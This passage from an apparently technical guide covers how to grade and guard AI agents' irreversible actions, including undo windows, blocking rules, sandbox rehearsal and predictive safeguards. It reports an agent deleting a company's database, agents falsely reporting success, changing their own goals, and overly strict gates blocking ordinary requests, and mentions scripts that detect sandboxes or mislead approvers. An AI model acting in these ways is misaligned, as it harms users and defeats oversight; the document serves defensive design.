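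Railway first indicated that it couldn't recover PocketOS's database, then restored it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab mentions that Railway keeps offsite backups for disasters such as hardware failure, but doesn't say that the data came from them. PocketOS's founder still spent hours helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Harm that remains after the best available repair, as it did here, is a residual loss.

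R4 is still the right grade despite the recovery. Nobody at PocketOS could have performed the recovery, and Railway had just told another customer that this kind of deletion was permanent. A grade should be based only on a recovery that somebody has promised and tested.

The same request would do less damage today because Railway has since changed the API. Volume deletions through the API can now also be undone for 48 hours (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026), and Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups too.

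How far an action can be undone depends on who is trying to undo it. In July 2026, a customer who had deleted a volume by mistake tried to reattach it with Railway's command-line tool. In the support thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), Railway's support bot explained that a deleted volume is effectively frozen and must be recovered through a link emailed to workspace administrators. The deletion is therefore R1 for an administrator during the 48-hour recovery window, but R3 for an agent that can't access an administrator's mailbox.

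Whether a customer can recover a volume's data also depends on whether they deleted the volume or wiped it. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help after replacing a volume in May and was told that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period but a wiped one can't be recovered. Railway's *Backups* page warns that wiping also deletes all of a volume's backups.

"Delete volume" is therefore too vague an entry for a list of graded actions. The entry should include the route, who can reverse the action and how long they have. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risk of agents' actions, includes the last two in its definition of a side effect. A change to an outside system counts as a side effect if the agent alone can't reverse it freely and instantly, within agreed limits on time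 and cost.

### Undo windows expire

An undo window of length W helps only if

T_notice + T_restore < W

where T_notice is the time until someone realises that something is wrong, and T_restore is the time they then need to undo it. If the subscription company's agent deletes the old storage volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour window closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. The monthly report that reads from the volume might not fail for another three weeks.

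The window for undoing a message is much shorter. Gmail users can choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. After that, nobody can recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. If an agent sends one email per second with a 30-second window, and an employee spots a mistake in the text after five minutes, the employee can stop only the last 30 of the 300 emails.

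Whether a refund can be canceled also depends on whether the agent uses the dashboard or the API. The payment company Stripe's help page *Canceling a refund* describes a "very short window" in which a business can cancel a card refund, and only from the dashboard. Through the API, a program can cancel only refunds that are waiting for the customer to do something, according to Stripe's *Cancel a refund*. An agent that works through the API therefore can't take back an ordinary card refund.

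Once the window has closed, the company has to charge the customer again. If the agent wrongly refunds the son who shares his father's name, the company can send him a payment link, but it gets the money back only if he pays. Even then, the company loses the processing fee from the original payment, which Stripe keeps (Stripe, *Refund and cancel payments*).

A documented undo may not work. In *Cannot restore my volume*, injung clicked the link in Railway's email and nothing happened, but then restored the volume from the activity feed. The agent also may not learn that there is a window for undoing an action. After Railway's change, meirelon noted in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the deletion confirmation did not mention the 48 hours. Teams should test each undo on something unimportant and record the window themselves.

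### What people have learned

Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, but Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if someone can delete the stored message. The two classifications concern different harms. A correction works reasonably well if the email gave the wrong refund date, but it doesn't help if the email contained another customer's card number.

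An agent usually can't rule out the second case for every message it sends, so R4 is the better starting point. Under R4, a manager can still read the template and authorize all 400 messages, knowing that no one can take them back.

The same applies to access rights. If an agent makes a private folder public for ten minutes, restoring the old setting takes one click, but anyone who opened the folder while it was public may have kept a copy. If a complete access log records no visitors, the change met the third requirement, but only by luck. Nobody could have known that when the agent made the change, so the grade beforehand should still be R4.

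Actions are harder to classify when the system automatically notifies people of a record change. Waghmare and Sufi's current convention is to ignore these incidental messages and grade only the change, though they acknowledge that a reviewer who counts the messages may choose a higher class. If merging two accounts emails a summary to the customer, a designer should count the message, because a father whose account was merged with his son's could receive the son's order history.

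### Many small changes

Actions that are easy to reverse one at a time can become hard to reverse together. Suppose an agent merges 400 pairs of accounts in two hours, and customers place 90 orders during that time. Restoring the database from a copy made that morning undoes the merges but loses the orders. Undoing only the wrong merges keeps the orders, but if a father and son have both ordered through a wrongly merged account, somebody has to work out who placed each order.

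Backups also expire. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If an agent introduces one small error a day and someone notices after two weeks, every remaining daily backup contains errors, and a team that has only daily backups has no clean version left.

An agent may also fail to reverse its own work exactly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields, such as accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music. Each task paired an edit with its inverse, so a perfect model would end up with the original document. For example, a model had to split a ledger into one file per expense category, then merge the files back together in date order. Each edit was made in a separate session, so the model making the second edit couldn't look at the original.

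The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8 out of 100 for similarity to the original after one such round trip and 80.9 after ten. The three strongest models in the test lost about a quarter of the content on average, mostly through occasional serious errors with no warning in the output. Python code was the only field in which most models scored at least 98 after ten round trips. Four of the models did slightly worse when given tools for editing files and running code, although the harness was basic.

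Stronger models now exist and may well score higher, but the lesson for designers doesn't depend on the exact scores. A stored copy of the original ledger would have restored it perfectly every time, so a designer shouldn't grade an edit R1 merely because the agent could be told to do the opposite.

Counting reversible tools misses all of this. Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of its available tools that only read or make reversible changes. They conclude that at least (1 − ρ)n of an agent's n calls can be expected to have effects it can't simply reverse. This holds only if the agent uses the other tools often enough. Suppose the agent in the invented task has six tools: two for reading and one each for merging accounts, refunds, emails and deletion. If merges are reversible, ρ is 0.5. With two reads per customer, the agent makes 2,001 calls, so the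 formula predicts at least 1,000 calls with such effects, but there are only 801. The formula also gives deleting the old volume no more weight than sending one email.

### The invented task, graded

The table assumes that the company uses Stripe for payments and Railway for storage, that the agent works through their APIs, and that emails go out immediately.

| Step | Grade for the agent | What would change the grade |
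|---|---|---|
| Merge accounts | R1 if the harness has saved both accounts and the agent may restore them | R3 once new orders need sorting by hand; R4 once a customer has seen someone else's data |
| Refund charges | R3, because the customer has to pay again | An employee may be able to cancel from the dashboard in the first moments |
| Email customers | R4 | Holding the emails in an outbox allows the company to withdraw them until release |
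| Delete old volume | R3 for 48 hours, because an administrator has to use the emailed link | R4 after 48 hours, or immediately if the agent wipes the volume instead |

The refunds also need a grade as a batch. One mistaken refund costs $50, which the company might write off, but it would have to chase up to 400 customers if the list were wrong. A limit on each refund doesn't help with that, so the agent also needs a limit on the total.

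The merges keep their R1 grade only while the saved accounts exist, so the harness should store a copy of all 800 accounts where the agent can't delete it.

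## Block actions whose preconditions fail

The agent in the invented task can't take back a refund or an email, so the harness has to catch a mistake in either before the call runs. Blocking rules can do this by comparing each proposed call with facts that already exist. Fixed rules run quickly and give the same answer whenever the facts are the same. But a badly written rule also stops legitimate calls, and an agent often fails to finish its task after a refusal.

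### The parts of a rule

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a consequence. The trigger is an event, such as a proposed bank transfer. The condition determines whether the rule applies to that event. The consequence can be to stop the action, ask the user, run a different action, or have the language model re-examine its plan.

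In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The rule's trigger is any transfer, its condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and its consequence is to ask the user. The transfer to the son goes through immediately, but a transfer to a new colleague called Bob would have to wait for the user's answer.

*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) uses a slightly different set of outcomes: allow the call, deny it, require approval, or change it, for instance by cleaning up its arguments. The system also logs every decision with the reason and a hint for correcting the call. A team needs such a log to count how often a rule blocked a call it should have allowed.

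Wang and colleagues report that their rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions in a benchmark and added only milliseconds of delay. The benchmark covers 25 known types of vulnerability, so the result may not apply to dangers that nobody has listed.

### From a written policy to a rule

Most company policies are written in prose, and somebody has to turn them into conditions that a program can test. *Think Before You Act* shows each step of this process for an airline's policy. Its agents work in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers ask for changes to their bookings, orders or phone service. The airline allows a cancellation if the customer has not flown any part of the trip and either the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or insurance covers the reason.

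1. A language model reads the policy and the description of the cancellation tool, then writes yes/no questions that each cover one fact, such as whether the customer really asked to cancel.
2. The model combines the questions into one logical expression. In simplified form, it is: not flown AND requested AND confirmed AND (within 24 hours OR cancelled by the airline OR business class OR insured).
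3. The model writes code for everything that the records can settle, such as the number of hours since the booking.
4. The developers run this code on logged calls, and the model corrects any false alarms it finds. On tasks kept aside for testing, this reduced false alarms from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct calls.
5. The developers drop any question that flags more than 10% of a tool's logged calls. This removed 17 of the 86 airline questions.

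When the agent proposes a cancellation, the code checks the records and a smaller model answers the remaining questions from the conversation. The second step matters because any one of the four grounds for cancelling is enough. If the code required all four, it would refuse a business-class passenger who has no insurance.

The last step works only if real violations are rare. If an agent breaks the same rule in one of every five calls, the filter will remove the question that catches it. A person should therefore review each question before dropping it.

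A rule can run without errors and still encode the wrong policy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its translations were syntactically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. In Wang and colleagues' tests with simulated robots, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules that rarely raised false alarms but missed about 29% of the hazards. Newer models probably do better at both tasks, but someone who knows the policy should still test each clause with one call that should pass and one that should fail.

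### A rule for the refunds

Suppose the subscription company's policy says: "If a customer has paid twice for one subscription, refund the second charge once." The rule could look like this:

```
rule refund_second_charge
trigger: before refund(customer, charge, amount)

read the ledger, both accounts and the task's current status

refuse if the manager has called off the refunds
refuse if the charge does not belong to this customer
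refuse if the charge already has a refund
refuse if the amount is not $50
refuse if no other $50 charge covers the same period
refuse if the task's total would exceed $20,000
refuse if the two accounts show different dates of birth
ask    if either date of birth is missing
ask    if any of these records cannot be read
allow  otherwise

log the call, the decision, the reason and the records used
```

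In the case of the father and son, the rule blocks the refund because their dates of birth differ. If the son never entered his date of birth, the question goes to an employee instead.

The rule checks the stored record directly and ignores the agent's account of it. In one task from *Reason Less, Verify More*, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents handled the task correctly in all 16 runs with a rule that checked the booking record, and in at most 1 of 16 without it.

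The developers also have to decide what happens when a check crashes. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, the call goes through, so that a crash doesn't block valid calls. For refunds, asking an employee is a better default, because the company can pay a customer a day late but may never recover a mistaken payment. The harness should also lock the ledger entry from the check until the payment, so that the entry can't change in between.

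### Conditions that suit a rule

Rules work well for conditions that the harness can look up. It can check whether the manager authorized this kind of action, whether an amount is below a limit, and whether a recipient's address matches the customer's record. It can enforce the order of steps, for instance by blocking deletion of the old volume until somebody has approved the merged accounts. It can also require evidence, such as proof that the agent has opened a record before changing it.

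Checking only which tool the agent calls is much less effective. Sigdel and Baral replayed sequences of tool calls in 225 runs and altered a fifth of the eligible calls to make them unsafe or invalid. Lists of allowed tools and checks on argument formats prevented none of the violations. Limits on argument values and the number of calls prevented 60%, and adding approvals and removing secrets from outputs raised this to 68%.

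The stricter rules also reduced the share of tasks completed, from 36% to 13% and then 7%. The calls came from fixed sequences, so no agent could respond to a refusal with a corrected call. This probably exaggerates the loss, except for agents that can't recover from a refusal.

### When blocking helps an agent succeed

Blocking doesn't always reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In the airline part of τ²-bench, the cancellation tool accepts any valid booking number, even when the policy forbids the cancellation. *Reason Less, Verify More* found that 78% of failures by GPT-4o mini, a small older model, left the database in a wrong state without any error message. In those cases, the agent could report success, and nothing in its record would contradict it.

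The researchers added four checks, which covered eligibility for cancellation, baggage allowances, attempts to change the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hadn't read. Each check either allowed the call or refused it and returned a reason. In 250 runs, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 750 new runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

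Most of the improvement came from the 26 of 50 tasks in which a check stopped at least one call. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was run only once.

Of the four checks, the cancellation check accounted for nearly all of the gain. It stopped 161 calls, all of them correctly. The baggage check stopped 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly, and removing it from a larger set of five checks raised the success rate by three percentage points. The checks were written for the same tasks they were tested on, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

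Such checks are redundant in the retail part of the benchmark, where the tools already reject forbidden calls and return an error. There were 40 successes in 64 runs without the extra checks and 37 with them. This difference could be chance, and a bug in one check explains much of it. A company that controls its own refund tool can therefore put the rule inside the tool, where it applies to every caller.

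Some of the benefit may come from the second attempt that a refusal gives the agent. *Think Before You Act* tested this on the airline tasks by refusing every proposed change once without checking it. With GPT-4.1 as the agent and a single run of each task, success stayed at 50% with these unchecked refusals, but rose to 72% with real checks and 68% with the code checks alone. With gpt-oss-120b, the unchecked refusals helped as much as the real checks. A team that wants to know whether its rules help should include the same comparison.

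### Evidence before an edit

A rule can also require the agent to investigate before it acts. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ECLoop, a system for agents that repair software. Such an agent may change a function after reading only that function, although other parts of the program depend on it. For each task, a language model lists what the agent should inspect before editing or submitting, such as the code that calls the function. Ordinary code then checks the agent's recorded commands against the list. If something is missing, ECLoop holds the edit and shows the agent what it still needs to inspect. The agent can read and search without restriction throughout.

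On 500 real software problems, ECLoop raised the share solved by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points across two models and two agent programs. It also reduced the text the models processed by 1.4% to 12.1%, because the agents spent less effort on poorly supported repairs. With GPT-5 mini in the simpler agent program, ECLoop solved 68 problems that the agent had failed without it, but failed 9 that the agent had solved. Asking the same model to review its own finished patch slightly lowered its score.

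In a smaller test on 100 of the problems, the agent solved 68 with the full system, 58 when ECLoop could not hold edits, and 63 without the running list of missing evidence, so both features seem to matter. But ECLoop can only confirm that the agent opened the relevant code, and the agent may still misunderstand it.

### What agents do after a refusal

Blocking an action leaves the agent with an unfinished task. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, one task failed in all five attempts because the agent kept failing the same check instead of finding a permitted plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a broader pattern in which blocked agents either fail the task or complete it in another unsafe way.

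The main evidence comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). Its checks intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. Agents that had at least one action refused went on to complete their task in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. The checks also at least doubled the amount of text processed.

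These figures probably overstate the problem for current systems. The agents were small open models with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and the same model that proposed an action also judged it. After three rejected attempts in a turn, the harness ran the last proposal anyway. The finding has the survey's lowest certainty grade. Still, it suggests that a high share of blocked violations doesn't show that the whole task ended safely, so a team should also count the tasks the agent finishes within the rules.

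Other systems also allow an action after repeatedly refusing it. The system built by Xu and colleagues releases an edit after holding it three times, and they trace the few successes that were spoiled to such releases. That may be tolerable for a code change that someone will review later, but a refund should stay blocked, and the harness should pass the case to an employee.

A check can also help the agent find a permitted action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that Agent-C, a system that steers the model towards a compliant call as it writes the request, raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%. In the refund example, an agent that reads "refused: charge already refunded on 3 May" in the log can move on to the next customer, whereas one that reads only "refused" may try again.

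### Blocking whatever is hard to undo

The rules so far ask whether the policy permits an action. A designer could instead refuse every action that nobody can undo, without asking whether it is correct. *POLAR* tests this idea. For each tool that changes something, a person first records how to reverse its effect, using five tiers:

| Tier | How the effect can be reversed | Score of the step, φ(u) |
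|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool reverses it exactly | w |
| T2 | It is reversible while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool offsets it at a known cost | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | It uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
| T5 | It reaches someone or something outside the system | 0 |

The weight w is the person's confidence in the entry, between 0 and 1. For example, if a tool can offset a flight change for a fee, with w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855.

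Before a call runs, POLAR reads the current state of the database and looks for a sequence π of steps that would undo the call. The weakest step sets the score for the whole sequence:

φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

The gate blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. With a loss of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the flight change would score 0.76, and the gate would block it. Taking the minimum makes sense because one step that can't be undone leaves damage, however easy the others are to undo. If an agent proposes a merge that scores 0.95 together with an email that scores 0, the pair scores 0. POLAR never tests the undo steps, so a high score reflects only what the person who wrote the entries believed.

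The researchers tested six models in three parts of τ²-bench, with 150 attempted runs for each combination. The table gives the change in the average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they added the gate:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Nemotron 9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
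| gpt-oss-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

Eight of the 18 combinations improved with the gate. The four weakest airline agents gained 0.11 to 0.18, while the two strongest scored lower. Retail scores fell for five of the six models. The one retail gain disappeared when the researchers compared only runs that finished without a technical error both with and without the gate.

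In retail, the gate most often blocked agents from returning or exchanging delivered goods or canceling pending orders. These are ordinary customer requests, but the tiers class them as effects outside the system and score them 0. The researchers also tested a language-model critic that read the conversation before allowing a call. In retail, it scored higher than POLAR with five of the six models, which fits the idea that a gate needs information about what the customer asked for. The researchers adapted this critic themselves, so the comparison is only rough.

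The same gate would stop the agent from finishing the invented task. It would allow the merges if the agent had a tool to split accounts again, but it would refuse the 400 emails, the deletion and probably the refunds. The customers would have one account each but still be missing their $50. Refunds and emails are hard to undo because they affect people outside the company, which is also why the manager wants them done. Being hard to undo is a good reason to check a call more carefully or ask a person, but a poor reason to refuse it outright.

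The airline gains don't show that the scoring works either. In a test that kept only tier T1, which contains no airline tools, the gate blocked nearly every change. The average score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, and some tasks require no changes, so a weak agent that can't change anything passes those tasks automatically.

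Task scores also can't measure how much harm a gate prevents. Suppose an agent tries to refund $50 to the wrong customer. If the refund goes through, the task scores 0 because the ledger is wrong. If a gate blocks the refund and the agent gives up, the task still scores 0 because the right customer has no refund. Measuring prevented harm would require labeling each of POLAR's 1,745 refused calls as harmful or harmless and as authorized or unauthorized, which nobody has done.

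### Signs that a rule set is failing

The best way to find faulty rules is to sample the calls each rule blocked in the refusal log and work out what share should have been blocked. This kind of review revealed the baggage check's 40 false stops, which were not apparent from the overall success rate because it had risen. *Think Before You Act* switched off one check for the airline tasks after that check flagged 26% of the hand-offs to human staff in otherwise successful conversations.

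A rule can also fail because it tests wording instead of effects. A rule against emails containing the word "password" blocks a harmless reminder to change one but allows a message with a customer's card number. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used three AgentSpec rules that checked for file deletion, certain web requests and access to system files, but the harmful cases in that study were different, such as agents that changed their own goal or did work nobody had requested. Better rules might catch some of these cases, but no list of dangerous commands describes them.

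Unlisted tools are another weak point, so the team should count calls to them. Incomplete entries are harder to notice. In POLAR, a tool with a recorded undo can pass even if its entry omits an irreversible effect, such as an automatic email to the customer.

A rule that never blocks a call may be broken, or there may have been nothing for it to block. One check in *Reason Less, Verify More* blocked no calls in 200 tasks on a different benchmark because the mistakes it was designed to catch didn't occur there. A team can check that a rule still works by regularly sending it a test call that it should block.

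Some incorrect actions break no rule. In *Think Before You Act*, 42 of the 101 proposed airline changes that people labelled incorrect failed none of the questions drawn from the policy. The questions covered what the airline allows, but not everything the customer asked for. Likewise, a refund can satisfy every line of the rule above even though the manager wanted the customer to get a free month instead.

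## Rehearse the action on a copy or in a simulation

A blocking rule can't check a merged account before it exists, but a rehearsal can produce that account, or at least an estimate of it, without changing the live accounts. Some tools have a preview option that lists the changes a call would make. The harness can also run the call on a copy of the system and then delete the copy. Or a model can predict the result based on how similar systems behave.

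### Previews from the tool itself

Terraform, a common tool for setting up cloud servers and storage, has a plan command that compares the desired setup with the existing one and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. *memorywire* (2026) specifies a similar step for the notes that agents store between sessions. When an agent proposes to add, merge or delete a note, the system shows a reviewer how the stored notes would change and saves the change only if the reviewer approves.

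Previews take little effort and are good at exposing a wrong target or scope. If the manager expects 400 merges and the preview lists 4,000, the difference is reason enough to stop the task.

A preview, or dry run, shows only what the tool's developers programmed it to work out. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers, offers a local dry run and a server-side one. The local dry run only prints the request. The server-side one puts the request through the server's checks without saving anything, so it can show that the server would reject or change the request. Neither starts the program, so neither can show that it would crash.

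The preview option may also be faulty, so a team should confirm that each preview it relies on leaves the real system unchanged. If the agent wrote the script, it also wrote the dry-run option, so one mistake can affect both the preview and the real run.

### Running the action on a copy

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes CAPER, a system that rehearses shell commands, the typed instructions that agents use to control a computer. CAPER takes a snapshot of an isolated environment, runs the command in it, and sends a short report of the effects to a language model. The report can list, for example, the files that a script such as cleanup.py deleted. The model then approves or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

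A copy of a business system can also expose automatic rules that tool replies don't mention. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a practice version of ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage IT equipment and support requests. The practice version had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows, which react to changes by making further changes. In one example, an agent gives a user a fourth device, and a workflow lowers the user's security clearance because the user has more than three. The next device on the agent's list now requires a higher clearance than the user has. A second workflow takes away devices that the user is no longer cleared for, but the agent sees only that its calls succeeded.

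These side effects can be extensive. The paper prints the log of one update to a support ticket, which made 88 recorded changes across four tables. The researchers gave agents 50 multi-step tasks, either with the tools' normal replies or with a list of every database change as well. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed without breaking a constraint:

| Model | Tool replies only | With the list of changes |
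|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 14% |

The agents received the list of changes after each action, so the experiment measures how useful the list is, not how well a rehearsal works. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may use the list better. Still, every model failed at least 70% of the tasks even with the list, so a team shouldn't rely on the agent alone to spot harm in a rehearsal. Ordinary code can help, for instance by flagging changes to any table that the task shouldn't affect.

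### What a copy leaves out

A rehearsal can do real damage if the copy can still reach the outside world. CAPER restores only files, so network requests and writes to remote services take effect before the approver decides. If a copy of the subscription company's system still holds the live mail password, rehearsing the task will send 400 real emails. The team has to remove live credentials and connect the copy to test versions of the mail server and the payment provider. A test version behaves only as its developers programmed it to, so it won't reveal that a customer's bank has already reversed a charge.

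Copies also lack the live system's traffic. The 400 merges might finish in ten minutes without trouble on an idle copy, but on the live database each merge may lock records that customers need to place orders, and some of those orders may fail. To find this out beforehand, the team would need to test the merges on a copy of similar size with realistic artificial traffic.

A rehearsal also covers only one run. *Shall We Approve?* warns that a command may behave differently on the next run if it depends on the time, chance or its environment. An attacker could write a script that detects the sandbox and runs harmlessly there, split a harmful change across several commands that each look safe, or plant text in the output to mislead the approver.

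A rehearsal can be very accurate when the copy contains everything relevant. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) saved a virtual computer's state, tried an action, recorded the screen and reset the machine. The rehearsed and live states differed in under 1% of cases, mostly because of advertisements or colors on web pages. But the researchers left out nine tasks that needed Google Drive credentials or that websites blocked as automated traffic, and outside services matter in tasks like these.

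### Predictions by a model

When a team can't build a copy, it can use a world model to predict what an action would do. The model takes the current state s_t and an action a_t and returns an estimate of the next state, ŝ_{t+1} = W(s_t, a_t).

ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2023) introduced the use of a language model to simulate an agent's tools. The model read a tool's description and the agent's call, then wrote a plausible reply. This let testers observe an agent with a bank account or a smart lock without building either. A second model graded the agent's behavior. Human reviewers judged that about two thirds of the failures ToolEmu found would be real-world failures. ToolEmu was for testing agents before release, but later systems use predictions to decide about individual calls.

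Later simulators also keep better track of state. *Gecko* (2026) instructs its model to update a record of the simulated system after every call that changes something, but not after calls that only read. If the agent deletes a file in step two, the file should still be missing in step nine. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes predictors of a single step from simulators that can follow a whole sequence of actions. Judging the agent's plan to merge, refund, email and delete would require a simulator, since the deletion matters only because of the earlier merges.

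### How accurate the predictions are

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tests how well models predict the reply that an agent's action would produce. A judge compares each of 2,170 predictions with the real reply, grades it on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness, and averages the grades into a score from 0 to 100. The paper's own model, trained for this task, had the highest overall score at 58.7, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The best score for tool calls through MCP was 70.1, compared with 59.2 for terminal commands and 37.8 for web searches. Of the five criteria, factual accuracy scored lowest.

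These scores, which aren't percentages of correct predictions, are too generous for judging safety. When a reply contains something that already existed in the environment, such as a file the agent didn't create, the judge accepts any plausible answer. That standard is reasonable for a simulator that wasn't given the file, but an action may be harmful because of what the file actually contains.

Gupta and colleagues used a stricter measure. They asked models to list the database changes that a call would cause and compared the predicted set P with the actual set A:

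score = |P ∩ A| / |P ∪ A|

For the ticket update with 88 changes, a model that predicted four of them correctly and nothing else would score 4/88, or about 5%. All models scored below 30% on average, and even the strongest almost never predicted the complete set. The models tended to predict the obvious change to the ticket and miss the changes in other tables. More capable models will probably do better, but they can't guess a company's private rules from general knowledge, so someone has to give them those rules or let them learn the rules from the system's logs.

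*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), another survey, warns that a confidently wrong simulator can be worse than having no simulator. A copy that lacks a component often produces an error, but a language model acting as the simulator fills the gap with plausible output.

### Whether agents make good use of foresight

Even a perfect prediction helps only if the agent uses it well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) offered nine models a simulator. The agent tasks were crossing a frozen lake on a grid, finding a location in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes and can get them stuck. At each step, the agent could act or first try an action in the simulator. The simulator was an exact clone of the environment, so its predictions were correct.

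Access to a simulator lowered the average success rate of six models, left one unchanged and raised two by only one or two percentage points. GPT-5 rose from 47% to 48%, while Llama 4 Maverick fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of tasks, Llama 4 Maverick in over 99% and the smallest Qwen model in 7%. When agents had to simulate before acting, average performance fell further. Agents often simulated repeatedly instead of making progress, and they succeeded less often on tasks with more simulator calls.

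Nguyen and colleagues found a similar limit in newer models. Their agent proposed three actions at each step, and a judge model chose one. Both had a tutorial for the task. The strongest model completed 71.0% of tasks when the judge was shown no future states, and between 70.1% and 72.3% when it was shown real screenshots of each action's result. The judge often failed to recognize progress or a completed task in the screenshots. The screenshots helped when there was no tutorial, which suggests that foresight is most useful when the agent has no other guide to what its actions do.

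Simulation can improve how an agent uses its tools without improving the final result. In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) had agents plan 24 tasks with simulated tool replies before making any real calls. The best combination raised the overall score from 36.1 to 44.8 and the share of tool calls that ran without an error from 77.7% to 100%, but the score for fulfilling the task fell from 46.8 to 32.8. The agents with a simulator carried out their plan without revising it, whereas the ordinary agent could respond to real results and correct its mistakes. The ordinary agent also used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that models process), about 49,000 per task, compared with up to 302,000 with simulation.

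None of these three experiments measured harm. An agent that navigates poorly with a simulator can still use it to avoid disasters, so the results for predictive safeguards matter more here.

### Predictive safeguards

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard that predicts both the immediate result of an action and its later consequences. In its motivating example, an agent changes a computer's main Python version to get one project running. The project works, but other services that need the old version break. The safeguard checks the predicted consequences against written policies, and if it finds a violation, the agent has to choose another action or revise its plan. The paper reports safety rates above 97.6% on two benchmarks. However, one of these consists entirely of planted instructions, which the researchers class as short-term risks, so the figure is weak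 evidence about damage that appears weeks later.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compared two ways of using predictions. Showing them to the agent often changed its actions without making them safer, and in one test lowered safety with both predictors. Forcing the agent to revise its actions based on the predictions worked better. For Terra, one of the models tested, this raised the safety score by 5.8 percentage points but lowered task completion by 4.7. In the more token-intensive of two settings, it also raised the average text processed per task from about 135,000 tokens to 850,000. A team that relies on predictions should therefore let them constrain the agent's actions, and expect lower task completion and more processing.

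A safeguard can also learn from rehearsals in advance, so that it doesn't need a new one for every action. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, trained a small model on the outcomes of many simulated runs. It estimates

V(z) = max over π of (min over t of ℓ(s_t))

where z is what the agent knows now, π is a way of acting from here on, and ℓ(s_t) is the distance from failure at time t. V is therefore the smallest safety margin that the agent would ever have if it acted as safely as possible. If V is negative, failure is already unavoidable.

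In one of their tests, a shopping cart held seven items worth $469.89, the budget was $50, and the agent could remove five items before checkout. An unprotected agent removed items worth $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, so a check on single steps would have approved all three. But the third removal made it impossible to stay within the budget, because the two cheapest items left cost $34.00 and $16.99, or $50.99 together. The agent's final total was $118.98.

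The trained safeguard kept seven of eight carts within budget, as did GPT-4o with instructions but no training. In a driving simulation, the trained safeguard steered the car safely to the goal in 77% of runs, compared with 44% for a model trained on another model's verdicts about single actions. A monitor that looked only one step ahead often warned too late for the car to recover. Training the safeguard requires a simulator with reliable outcomes, which few companies have for their own systems.

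### Rehearsing how people will react

Testing an agent on a copy of a customer database doesn't show how customers will react, so their reactions have to be simulated with a model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 language models that played users in customer-service tasks. The simulated users made the tasks easier and inflated the agents' success rates. They also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people expressed dissatisfaction when it was warranted.

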